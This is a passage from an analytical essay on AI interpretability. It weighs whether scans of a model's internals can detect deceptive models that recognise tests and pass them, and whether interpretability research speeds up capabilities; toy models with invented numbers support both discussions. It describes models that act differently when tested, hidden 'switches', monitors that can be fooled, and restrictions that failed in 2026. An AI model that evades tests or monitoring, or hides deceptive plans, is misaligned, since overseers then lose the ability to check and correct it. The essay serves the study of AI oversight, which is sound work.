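Testers can therefore make progress without interpretability, by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. They can also edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that would tempt a misaligned model. These are good ideas, so the claim that only studying a model's internals can help is too strong. But the formula shows how hard it is to get a guarantee this way. To ensure that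 no action's probability is more than 0.001 higher in use than in tests, the model's observations could reveal at most 0.0000005 nats about whether it is being tested, compared with about 0.7 nats for a clue that settles the question completely. Testers who want to rule out rare but disastrous actions are unlikely to make tests that similar to real use.

### Can researchers read the internals well enough?

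Even if behaviour cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones, it doesn't follow that internals can. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reverse-engineering a large model is probably infeasible. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. Any summary must therefore omit something, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

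They also cite interpretability's poor track record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different set of texts. A DeepMind team worked for months to find the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components did worse after a slight change in the task's format.

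Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been close to zero, which now seems too harsh. Gao's circuit for closing quotation marks has since passed the kind of test that these methods failed, although only in a small model built to be readable. Their alternative, representation engineering, also reads a model's internals. It looks for patterns of activity spread over many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. They reinterpret Amodei's MRI comparison to fit this approach, since an MRI shows which parts of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Their objection therefore applies only to one way of getting evidence from internals, while the premise requires only that some way works. A tester who wants to know whether a model has noticed a test needs a reliable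 sign of that, but doesn't need a complete account of the model.

Researchers who found a plan to deceive inside a model would have strong evidence of a problem, but they would learn much less from finding nothing. Nanda doubts that any method can guarantee a model's honesty, and there are good reasons for this doubt. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, and signs of deception could be in the part they miss. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or even 99.99%, and researchers have no complete, correct account of a model against which to check the percentage. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools give misleading results.

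It would be inconsistent to dismiss behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them, and then to trust a scan that might miss the same model. An imperfect scan can still be useful, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a switch that makes it pass every test. If a well-behaved model would pass every test too, passing leaves the chance at 10%. Now add a scan that detects 70% of such switches and gives a false alarm for 5% of good models. After a clean scan, the chance of a hidden switch is

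(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%.

If a scan detected just 10% of switches, a clean result would lower the chance that a switch is present only to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate for switches that arise without being planted.

Even 3.4% is far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe, so a scan of this quality could only be one of several layers of protection. Probes that need little compute might check every conversation and trigger a slower, more accurate monitor when they flag one. Layers are most useful when they fail in different cases. A scan that is less accurate than behavioural testing is still useful if it catches some of the models that fool the tests.

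Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not show whether the model can be trusted. Santos-Grueiro regards interpretability as a possible remedy, but he notes that researchers have yet to show that particular internal features indicate robust good behaviour rather than a habit that holds only in tests. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what a model computes, from whether the model is right about the world. Someone who read the shortcut-taking agent's rule would learn that it depends on guardrails, but would still have to find out whether the bridges in real use have them.

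### Can people be safe without trusting the model?

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, doubts that safety has to depend on trusting the model. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. A filter can block a harmful answer without anyone knowing why the model wrote it. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on the access that people give it. A model that could work out how to rob a bank cannot carry out the robbery if it has no way to send instructions to the bank's computers.

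In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argued that people can always understand a system at a higher level, through its design, goals, inputs, outputs and results. He thought careful validation mattered much more than a detailed account of the mechanism, and pointed out that aviation systems are complex yet come with strong safety guarantees.

Aviation engineers get those guarantees by a method that developers cannot use for language models. They start with properties that must always hold, such as that a control surface responds when the pilot moves a control, and then add spare actuators so that it still responds if one fails. Nobody designs the parts of a language model this way, because its parameters come from training. Kroll knew that learned systems are hard to understand mechanically, but he argued that people who cause harm by using inadequate technology are guilty of malpractice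 and cannot defend themselves by calling it inscrutable. A company that sells a general-purpose model would struggle to meet this standard, because it would have to show that the model is fit for an enormous range of uses, partly through tests that the model may recognise as tests.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) observes that people trust one another even though they are opaque too. It argues that an opaque military system could earn trust by working as intended in repeated tests. But people who give others dangerous responsibilities seldom rely on a good record alone. Banks require two signatures for large payments because a dishonest employee can behave well for years. The human comparison therefore supports Kapoor's safeguards more than it supports trust in a model that has passed its tests.

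Kapoor's reply works well for a model that drafts emails, since a person can read each one before sending it. It works less well as companies let models act for longer with less supervision, because each new kind of access gives the model some of the power he wants to withhold. The break-outs of 2026 also showed that restrictions can fail. Filters and limits on access reduce how much people need to trust a model, but they give little evidence of what it would do if they failed.

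### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong version of the argument holds that nobody should trust a system without understanding how it works. Aspirin is a counterexample, because people had good reason to rely on it long before anyone knew how it worked, and a doctor who applied the rule consistently would have to give up many useful drugs. The rule may also demand something impossible. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) treats explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and concludes that an explanation can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's interests. More knowledgeable explainers may find it harder to explain themselves, so people who use systems that know much more than they do may always have to take something on trust. Amodei defends a weaker version, that it is unacceptable for humanity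 to be *totally* ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He counts every partial advance as useful and says that other ways of reducing the risk are also needed.

The weak claim is that understanding a system adds evidence that nothing else supplies. For narrow systems, understanding is often a convenience, because a good enough trial would eventually provide the same assurance, but that convenience can matter a great deal. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models, but it ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. A trial would have exposed the problem only after patients had been harmed, whereas someone who could see how the model treated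 asthma could have caught it beforehand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of an opaque system can make doctors who work with it more accurate.

The weak claim is most convincing for models that can recognise tests. For these models, more testing of the same kind adds little, and better-disguised tests help only until the model learns to recognise those too. As far as anyone knows, a model has much less control over its activations than over its answers. Evidence from internals can therefore reveal things that behaviour would conceal, provided that developers have not trained the model to pass the internal checks.

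This shows that slow progress in interpretability is a loss, but not how large a loss. A scan that lowered the chance of a hidden switch from 10% to 3.4% would be very valuable, and a long delay would be alarming. If it lowered the chance only to 9.5%, developers would lose little by waiting and might do better to spend the money on tighter restrictions. The best evidence on detection rates comes from audits of models with planted goals.

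## The argument that understanding models speeds up capabilities

The argument for relief is that model developers can also read interpretability results, such as an auditor's explanation of how a model recognises tests, and might use them to improve their models. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan gave one of the fullest early accounts of this argument in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), a post that also collects the opinions of several other safety researchers. They wanted to know which findings researchers should publish, so they had to explain how understanding a model could make it, or its successors, stronger.

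### How understanding could strengthen models

In the simplest case, an interpretability project directly produces a better model. A researcher might redesign a network to make it easier to understand and discover that the new design also learns faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. The closest was the SoLU project, which made networks somewhat easier to understand with almost no loss in performance.

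Interpretability findings can also give other researchers ideas. By 2023, induction heads, a mechanism that Anthropic had studied in language models, had inspired two new architectures. Concern about one of them, H3, was part of the reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*.

Interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development too. Developers who fine-tune a model usually judge the result by its answers. If they could check the model's internals for the concept they were trying to teach, they could abandon a bad attempt early. As an invented example, suppose each attempt takes ten days and the fifth one succeeds, for a total of 50 days. A check that exposed each failure after two days would reduce the total to 18 days (4 × 2 + 10). The saving would be the same whether the developers were teaching the model to be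 honest or to write better code. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* makes this point by calling interpretability a general-purpose debugger.

Another commenter there had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability gains, because most advances other than scale seemed to come from adjusting architectures and keeping whatever worked. A conversation about costs made the commenter less sure. As models grow, each experiment becomes more expensive, so researchers have more reason to look for ideas elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious source.

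Developers could also use evidence from inside a model as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A developer could change the reward from *r*, the human rating, to *r* − *λd*, where *d* is a probe's estimate of the probability that the model is being dishonest and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If this worked, the model would be more honest and more useful, because customers want answers they can rely on.

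In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Nanda thought interpretability-assisted RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He wanted researchers to try it anyway, partly to learn whether it would break the interpretability technique and make the model's failures subtler. Amodei advises keeping scans out of training because of the same worry.

The last route is commercial. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that striking results might get more people excited about AI, but they expect this effect to be small and think such results might even draw some researchers out of capabilities work. Trust could matter more. If Amodei is right that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes, a tool that set such limits would open new markets, and the revenue could pay for larger models. Investors already see money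 in interpretability, and valued Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The valuation doesn't show whether Goodfire's customers will want safer models, stronger ones or both.

The trust route may apply only in limited cases. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in an AI system, whereas interacting with the system as a black box is both. The wide use of chatbots that nobody can explain fits this view. Chatbot use is weaker evidence about fields such as mortgage lending, where the law may require an explanation however much people like the system.

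### Why a harmless record may mean little

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had so far caused very few capability gains. Most advances had come from a mixture of high-level insights and trial and error, and hardly any from a detailed understanding of a particular network. They did not find this reassuring, because they suspected that a tool's potential effect on capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Better tools produce better insights, which help with both. Interpretability might therefore have caused few gains only because its tools were still weak.

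Suppose the gain in capabilities is proportional to how well researchers understand models. If they understand almost nothing, the gain will be close to zero whether the effect of understanding is large or small. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a period in which researchers understood so little.

Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do. If one finding in 200 gave capabilities a large boost, for example, a set of 50 findings would include none of these 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78).

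Nanda agreed that the field had had little effect on either alignment or capabilities because researchers were not yet good at it, but he was less concerned. He thought this work would be far better on balance than most capabilities research, even though he expected its benefits for alignment and capabilities to be fairly closely correlated if researchers did come to understand models. He worried about findings that would directly help someone build a stronger model, but he thought trying to foresee every indirect effect was too hard and likely to paralyse people.

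He also said he would be surprised if his own work on grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, turned out to be directly useful for capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* records that the designers of Hyena, the other new architecture, thanked a 2023 paper of his among their inspirations. This counts slightly against his view, but it doesn't show that Hyena depended on the paper.

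A contributor who signed as Richard was even less worried. He thought publishing nearly all mechanistic interpretability research was straightforwardly good, and that there were far more important things to worry about.

### One tech tree?

Lucius, another contributor who gave only his first name, made the strongest version of the proportionality claim. He thought proper alignment required researchers to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C, without training it. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also build far better ones, he argued, because developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork, and he saw little sign that these were close to the best that existing hardware and data allow.

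The 2023 post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* raises a similar worry about turning GPT-4 into readable code. A modular program with GPT-4's abilities would be much easier to optimise than a mass of parameters, and an AI system might be able to use the readable code to improve itself.

In a comment, Lucius described alignment and capabilities as "all one tech tree", a reference to the charts in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before others. He pointed out that quantum mechanics does not divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. He thought controlling a powerful AI was probably harder than creating one, so anyone who solved alignment would already have worked out most of how to build a very powerful system.

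The physics example supports him less than it first appears to. Reactors and bombs depend on the same theory but need different engineering. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains less than 5% of the isotope U-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Governments can therefore permit reactors and watch for bomb-making, although a country that can make reactor fuel is closer to being able to make a bomb.

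Interpretability has applied branches of this kind. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves thought that probes carried less risk than fundamental insights, and that finding yet another circuit carried very little. Their claim that safety and capability benefits are proportional is therefore most plausible for general understanding, and much less plausible if it means that every project has the same ratio of the two.

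Later examples also suggest that the ratio varies. In August 2025, Potts argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had already led to many improvements in models, but he admitted that he had no comparable success story for safety. He advised the field to produce more improvements and focus less on safety, which would win over sceptics but is close to the opposite of what Soares would want. Anthropic's repaired test of Sonnet 4.5, which came later, clearly helped safety, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone build a stronger model.

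In reply to examples like this, Lucius accepted that weak tools were quite safe, but he didn't think they helped much with alignment. The disagreement is about how much understanding safety needs. If developers have to understand a model completely before they can trust it, they will probably learn a great deal about building stronger models on the way. But if partial tools are enough for much of safety work, researchers may be able to avoid most of that knowledge.

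### Does readability cost performance?

Stephen Casper, who also contributed to the post, pointed out that more interpretable models had usually been less capable. Researchers have tried training networks to keep concepts separate, dividing networks into modules, and forcing information through narrow bottlenecks. These methods tend to make a network easier to understand but worse at its task. Casper acknowledged exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures. But if the pattern held, companies competing on performance would have little use for these methods. Gao's sparse models fit the pattern, since they are readable but far too inefficient for commercial use.

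However, Casper's point applies only to research that changes a network to make it readable, because explaining an ordinary network as it is doesn't require accepting a weaker model. If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are already readable, then researchers can understand them without losing performance, and that loss no longer protects against capability gains. This would help auditors, but it should worry anyone who relied on that protection.

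Some people doubt that interpretability research would add much to the enormous effort already going into capabilities. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that many people are already trying to improve training performance and find it hard, so people who are not trying will probably not do it by accident. Another replied that anyone who wanted to build very powerful AI as fast as possible would do a good deal of interpretability research, and would probably want to hire Chris Olah. The two discussed odds on whether good engineers would include any of Olah's interpretability work in a top ten list of things to read to get better at their job. The first commenter thought the engineers would mostly recommend advice on debugging and using software libraries.

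That disagreement is about how engineers work now. Experiments on the largest models are expensive, and if they become more so, people trying hard to improve performance will have a stronger reason to read Olah's work.

### Would the capability gains come first?

Soares mainly worries that serious capability gains will arrive before the safety benefits. This prediction is a guess, and he gives little argument for it, but there is a plausible reason to expect it. A developer can profit from understanding one part of a model, whereas an auditor who wants to declare the model safe has to understand every part that could hide a problem.

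Suppose ten parts of a model contain inefficiencies that a developer could fix, and ten other parts could hide a plan to deceive. Researchers understand each part with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that they understand at least one inefficient part is 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰, and the chance that they understand all ten possible hiding places is *f*¹⁰. When *f* is 0.3, the first chance is 97% and the second is about six in a million. Even when *f* is 0.9, the second is only 35%.

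The calculation changes if the auditor wants to find problems rather than prove that there are none. If three of the ten hiding places contained part of a deceptive plan, researchers who understood 30% of the model would have a 66% chance of understanding at least one of them (1 − 0.7³). Soares's order is therefore plausible for proving safety but much less plausible for finding faults. How worrying that is depends on whether finding faults one at a time would be enough, and Soares clearly doesn't think it would.

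Some people who expect interpretability to improve capabilities welcome those gains. One reply to Soares is that advances based on understanding should themselves be understandable. Another reply compares interpretability tools with early cars and guns, which improved through many small changes as people used them. Its writer would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that more efficient, more readable models might be better than models improved by scale and guesswork.

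But they expected developers to start modifying such models by trial and error almost immediately, making them less readable. A commenter added that people can build an AI system from components they understand without understanding the whole system. The benefit would last only if developers kept their models readable even after doing so began to reduce performance, and Casper's examples suggest that it eventually would.

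### What the steam engine comparison supports

Dean Ball compares neural networks with steam engines to point out that people have relied on poorly understood machines before, and that a science eventually followed. The comparison also bears on whether slow progress in interpretability holds back capabilities.

The early history of steam engines suggests that a lack of understanding may not slow a technology much. *The Beam Engine* (Linscott, 2026) describes an engine that continuously produced about fifteen horsepower, roughly the power of 150 people. Builders got a long way without a theory of heat, much as AI developers have without a theory of neural networks. If capabilities can grow rapidly without understanding, then slow progress in interpretability does little to delay them and gives little reason for relief.

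The history of high-pressure steam is more favourable to the argument for relief. Early boiler builders did not know how to use high-pressure steam safely, so they made engines stronger by widening the pistons. The force on a piston is pressure times area, so doubling the diameter quadruples the force. Quadrupling the pressure would have the same effect without a larger piston. When builders learned to handle high pressure, engines became both safer and more powerful, and people who worry about capability externalities expect interpretability to do the same for AI.

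Thermodynamics later explained why hotter steam can make an engine more efficient. No engine can turn more than 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the absolute temperature of the heat source and *T*c is that of the place where the engine discards heat. With a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19% for steam at 100°C and about 36% for steam at 200°C, which requires much higher pressure. But Richard Trevithick and others were already building high-pressure engines before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of this theory in 1824. The theory explained an improvement that engineers had already made, so the comparison is weak evidence that a science of neural networks would suddenly transform them.

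Safety also advanced without theory. In 1679 Denis Papin demonstrated his digester, a sealed cooking pot that trapped steam. Early versions tended to burst, so he fitted a weighted lever over a vent, and steam escaped when the pressure lifted the weight. Linscott calls this the first steam safety valve. Papin could learn from his failures because a burst pot is obvious and usually survivable. Developers can learn from many AI failures in the same way, but a model that recognises tests might show no sign of a problem until it could do much more damage. The steam engine therefore supports trial and error more as a way of making machines stronger than as a way of keeping advanced AI safe.

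### Tools that look better than they are

Another argument for relief is that an immature interpretability tool could look reliable and lead a developer to take risks they would otherwise avoid. This argument applies even if interpretability doesn't make models stronger.

In the earlier invented example, a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden switch. Its developer believes that a clean scan has lowered the chance to 3.4%. That is below its limit of 5%, so the developer gives the model wide access to other computers. But if the scan detects only 10% of switches, the true chance is still about 9.5%. If a switch would also do five times as much damage with wide access, the expected damage has risen from 0.10 to about 0.48, where 1 is the damage a switch would do under the old restrictions. The developer's overconfidence added far more expected damage than the small amount of information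 from the scan removed.

Some interpretability results have looked better than they were, such as the "God" feature that Astral Codex Ten describes. A tool could also work as intended and still give false comfort. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* quotes Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody scans it. A robot that cleans factories has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan to do so. A scan for deceptive thoughts would then find nothing, even though the model might still take the chance when it came.

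The reaction to Cammarata's essay shows how quickly confidence can grow. Roon wrote that researchers could start turning alignment into a "normal science". Mowshowitz thought some of the hype had got out of hand and that the essay did not show alignment would soon be under control. IBTimes UK noted that arguments about public trust, oversight and regulation would weaken if models turned out to be more readable than people had claimed. A government that relaxed its rules because of a preliminary audit of neurons would be making the same mistake as the developer with the bad scan.

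False assurance from an interpretability tool does harm only if somebody would have been more careful without the tool. Companies already release models they can't explain, based mainly on behavioural tests, so a misleading scan may often change nothing. Such a scan matters most when a developer is undecided about releasing a model, or when rules require evidence of safety and a scan would count.

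Developers can also use immature tools without relying on them. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk correctly, he would, for the near term, have large teams of people and AI systems try to expose its weaknesses, and would base his main risk assessment on what they found. He would invest in interpretability to strengthen those tests and to prepare for the time when they stopped working. A developer who followed this plan would lose little if a particular scan was poor.

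The risk of false assurance is also a weak reason to welcome slow progress. The harm comes from people overestimating how well a tool works, and slow progress could leave developers with misleading tools for years. They could reduce that overconfidence much sooner by testing each tool on models with known faults and publishing how many faults it missed.

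## A simple model for weighing the two effects

Better interpretability could help developers find a hidden fault in a model and also help them train a stronger one. Anyone who accepts both arguments needs a way to compare the effects. The usual starting point is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

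Bostrom doubted that governments could stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if a few people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

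The principle doesn't specify which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom used it to argue for developing superintelligence early, because a superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Many people now use the same principle to argue for caution about AI.

For years, people discussed the idea mainly within a small community, and much of the discussion took place on internet forums. *Differential technology development* was, as far as its authors knew, the first academic article to set out the principle in full. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, differential progress generalises Bostrom's proposal. This broader idea suits interpretability, which produces knowledge as well as tools, but it is hard to apply to a finding that both raises and lowers risk. Bostrom called developments that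 help attack and defence equally "neutral", but judging whether two effects are equal requires measuring them in the same unit.

### The safety margin

Time is a convenient unit. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *D* be the number of years until AI is dangerously capable, and *S* the number of years until people know how to make such AI adequately safe. The safety margin is

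*M* = *D* − *S*

and it is positive if safety arrives first. Let *p* stand for progress in interpretability, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as anyone realistically hopes for. This progress brings safety forward by *a*(*p*) years and dangerous capability forward by *c*(*p*) years, so the new margin is

(*D* − *c*(*p*)) − (*S* − *a*(*p*)) = *M* + *a*(*p*) − *c*(*p*).

Interpretability helps when *a*(*p*), the number of years it brings safety forward, is greater than *c*(*p*), the number of years it brings danger forward. If danger is eight years away and safety is nine, the margin is −1 year. If progress in interpretability then brings safety forward by three years and danger by one, safety is six years away and danger is seven, so the margin becomes +1 year.

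A project can produce more capability knowledge than safety knowledge and still increase the margin. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain look for the highest ratio of capability knowledge to safety knowledge that a project can produce and still do good. In the model above, that limit depends on how fast each field is already moving. Suppose the world produces 100 units of capability knowledge and 5 units of safety knowledge a year. A project that adds 4 units of capability knowledge and 1 unit of safety knowledge brings danger forward by 4/100 of a year (about two weeks) and safety forward by 1/5 of a year (about ten weeks).

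Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, also doubt that accidental contributions from safety work would add much to the deliberate effort to build more capable systems. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) argues, however, that most AI research has little to do with the systems that could become dangerous. Its example is robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. A leading conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, many of them about patching current products. The post guesses that a safety researcher's contribution effectively adds to the work of about ten people. If only 10 of the 100 units in the earlier example bear on dangerous AI, and all four of the project's units do, the project brings danger forward by 0.4 years and does more harm than good.

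### Three possible cases

The effect of further progress depends on how *a* and *c* grow with *p*. The table gives the net gain, *a* − *c*, in years for three cases.

| Progress *p* | Both effects proportional | Capability gains start late | Safety gains start late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

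In the proportional case, *a* = 2*p* and *c* = *p*, so the net gain is *p*. Swapping the two formulas would make it −*p*. In both cases, more progress makes the effect larger but never changes its sign. Someone who believes both effects are proportional to progress can therefore see slow progress as a loss or as a relief, but can't consistently expect it to change from one to the other.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that capability and safety benefits are proportional, but this leaves open which benefit is larger. Nanda and Lucius hold similar views, and Nanda thinks the balance is good. Lucius allows that some insights may favour safety a little, but in a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post he doubted that anyone could identify them in advance. He thought the field would often find out which ones they were only years after publication.

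*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* is more hopeful that people can choose well between techniques. It argues that they should estimate how much each technique shortens the time to powerful AI and how much it improves the chance of success, instead of labelling it "alignment" or "capabilities". RLHF does poorly by this standard, because it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product and much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The post also predicts that many people who join AI companies to work on safety will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find it, and settle for one they can barely defend to their acquaintances. It suggests that researchers who have many ideas and drop them easily will do better.

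In the second case, safety gains come steadily, with *a* = 2*p*, but capability gains start only when *p* passes 0.5. Above that point *c* = 5(*p* − 0.5), and the net gain is

2*p* − 5(*p* − 0.5) = 2.5 − 3*p*.

The gain peaks at +1.0 when *p* = 0.5, falls to zero near 0.83 and reaches −0.5 at *p* = 1. Between 0.5 and 0.83, interpretability has done more good than harm overall, but each new result does more harm than good. At *p* = 0.7, for example, the field has added 0.4 years to the margin, but that gain is a bad reason to continue in the same way. Slow progress is therefore a loss below the threshold of 0.5 and a relief above it. Soares's advice to grow the field now and restrict its findings later makes sense if he is right that researchers are still some way below that threshold.

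In the third case, capability gains come steadily, with *c* = *p*, but safety gains start only at *p* = 0.5, after which *a* = 4(*p* − 0.5). Stopping at *p* = 0.5 is the worst outcome, a net loss of half a year. Progress remains a net loss until about *p* = 0.67, where the two effects balance, and full success gains a year. Anthropic's repaired test of Sonnet 4.5 counts against a strict version of this case, because partial understanding did improve safety. It fits a weaker version in which the early safety gains are small.

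Soares probably accepts something like both thresholds, with capability gains starting first. If capability gains started at 0.5 and safety gains at 0.8, all progress between those points would reduce the margin.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares gives a reason why safety gains might come late. In his toy model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Safety therefore takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the margin is at most one year. Research that completed all 900 divisible person-years, but brought dangerous AI forward by two years, would reduce that margin to −1 year. It would have *c* = 2 and *a* =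 0, even though it did nine tenths of the work that safety needs.

His clearest example of divisible work is a large army of people studying an AI's mind with transparency tools, which sounds much like interpretability. But one respondent pointed out that parts of interpretability also have to happen in sequence, such as working out how to interpret a new architecture. Another accepted his conclusion only if safety requires a comprehensive theory. This respondent argued that a less rigorous craft might be enough for AI with roughly human ability, which could then help people develop the craft for its successors.

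Even the 25 years might not be fixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and coordinate research as a technology that can improve, with teams of AI agents as an example. Such teams might shorten the slow part of safety research, but capability researchers could use them too.

### 1a3orn's six months

1a3orn, a pseudonymous commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for widely used inspection tools. In the model, this means *c* is 0.5 and 1a3orn thinks *a* is larger, though the comment doesn't estimate *a*.

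1a3orn expects the tools to improve gradually through use, so the safety and capability effects would both grow gradually, as in the proportional case.

Much depends on how developers use the tools. Suppose safety would come two years sooner if every developer used them for safety checks, and the benefit grew in proportion to the share of developers who did so. At least a quarter of developers would then have to make those checks for the trade to be worthwhile (0.25 × 2 = 0.5). Developers who used the tools only to improve performance would add to *c* but not to *a*. The trade looks good if the tools mostly reveal faults that other tests miss, but bad if they mostly make training cheaper.

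### What the margin leaves out

The model uses a single date for the arrival of adequate safety, which assumes that every developer would use a safety method as soon as it existed. Competition makes this doubtful, because a company that spends more on reducing large-scale risks has less to spend on beating its rivals.

Guest and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a partial improvement in safety makes a risky release profitable. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn a developer 10 and give everyone else benefits worth another 10. An accident would cost 200, of which the developer would pay 40. The developer gains from releasing the model if the chance of an accident is below 25% (10/40), but society gains only if it is below 10% (20/200). An interpretability tool that cuts the chance from 30% to 15% leads the developer to release a model it would have withheld. The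 expected damage is 30 and the benefits are 20, so the release leaves society 10 worse off. A tool that cut the chance to 5% would leave society 10 better off. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that regulators could block releases when the chance of an accident is between the two limits.

The model also leaves out who holds the knowledge. Bostrom made an exception to his "neutral" verdict for developments by responsible countries, which would gain an advantage over potential enemies. His 2014 restatement of the principle, quoted in *Differential technological development*, includes who develops a technology and in what context. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that safety researchers, too, have to think through how the people who receive their ideas will use them. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* gives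 the example of methods that prevent harmful output, which can also help a government censor and manipulate. A finding that moved both dates by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged, but it might still help a careful developer overtake a reckless one, or the reverse.

Interpretability could also lead governments to restrict AI development if researchers found clear evidence inside a widely used model of a plan to deceive. If this delayed dangerous capability by *r* years, the net gain would be *a* − *c* + *r*. If capability gains start late, any delay of more than half a year would turn the loss at *p* = 1 into a gain. One reply to Soares's toy model was that effects on the attitudes of future AI developers often matter more than effects on timing. But *r* could also be negative. Guest and colleagues note that warnings about AI may attract people to it by implying that it could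 be very powerful. Concern about large-scale AI risks contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

A year's gain also matters more when the margin is likely to be small. Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution centred on −2 years. Gaining a year raises the chance that safety arrives first from 42% to 46% if the standard deviation is 10 years, and from 16% to 31% if it is 2 years. The margin also doesn't measure how soon danger and safety arrive. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes these ways of slowing down. If danger and safety both arrive a year sooner, their order and the margin stay the same, but people working on other protections have a year less.

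Finally, some capabilities may help safety more than they increase the danger. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* proposes improving AI models' reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as philosophical questions, because that ability might be especially useful in safety research. An interpretability finding that improved such reasoning could raise *a* by more than *c*.

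### Publishing, staging and secrecy

Publication can raise both *a* and *c*, because safety researchers and capability researchers read the same papers. If *a* is larger at every level of progress, researchers should publish everything. Hobbhahn and Chan list the benefits of publishing: more people can build on the work, newcomers can find the field, researchers can make careers in it, and critics can catch mistakes. But publication can lower *a* too. Once a test for deception is public, developers can train models to pass it, so Hobbhahn and Chan want to keep some tests unpublished.

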